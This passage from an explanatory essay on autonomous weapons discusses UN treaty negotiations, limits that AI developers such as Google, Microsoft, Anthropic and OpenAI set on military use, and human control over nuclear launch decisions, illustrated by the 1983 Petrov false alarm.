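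WGCU reports that Washington had wanted five years to draft voluntary guidelines. Accounts differ on what some of its allies wanted. WGCU lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries calling for binding rules on a strict timetable, while Antena 3 lists them, with Britain, among those that preferred a voluntary agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, spoke at the Security Council, and the ICRC (2026) published her speech under a title saying that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond "the limits of human control".

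Supporters could write a treaty without the countries that object, as others did for landmines. It would bind only those that joined, and the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons might stay out. A treaty can still have some influence on countries that refuse to sign it. The United States never ratified the landmine treaty but reduced its stockpiles of mines.

### Developers who set their own limits

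Some firms that supply the software have tried to restrict its use. In 2018, after staff protests, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. That September, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports that the military had used them to store Palestinians' phone calls.

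In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. He didn't argue that they were wrong in themselves. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

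The Pentagon argued that an elected government should decide how to use lawful weapons, and that a contractor shouldn't have a veto. This is persuasive on whether autonomous weapons are ever acceptable, because one company's managers shouldn't settle that question. It is less persuasive on whether a particular model works well enough, because the developer may know that better than the buyer, and engineers in other industries often refuse to certify a product for a use they think is unsafe. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and published terms that bar its systems from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. Since the directive requires appropriate judgement rather than control of each attack, that restriction may rule out less than it appears to.

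### Nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they have not managed to turn this principle into a binding rule for smaller weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle in Lima on 16 November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The 2024 statement was a declaration of policy by the two leaders and included no means of checking whether either country kept to it.

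A defender of the gradual view can support keeping nuclear launch decisions with humans as readily as Heyns could have, because a machine could not be judged on its record. There is no record of decisions to launch nuclear weapons in response to an attack, and no way to collect one. A simulation would test only the situations its designers had imagined, and a mistake could kill millions of people within an hour.

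The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the warning was false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably caused the alarm. Petrov had reasons for doubt that did not come from the system, and enough authority for his report to count. He also distrusted the system because it was new, and an officer who had watched it work perfectly for twenty years might have passed the warning on.

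The Lima statement covers the decision to use the weapons but doesn't mention the software that detects a launch, estimates where the missiles will land or lists the possible responses. A president may have only minutes to choose, with no information except what those systems provide. He would then be in much the same position as the bank employee who has only a credit score to go on, even though nobody would dispute that a human had given the order.
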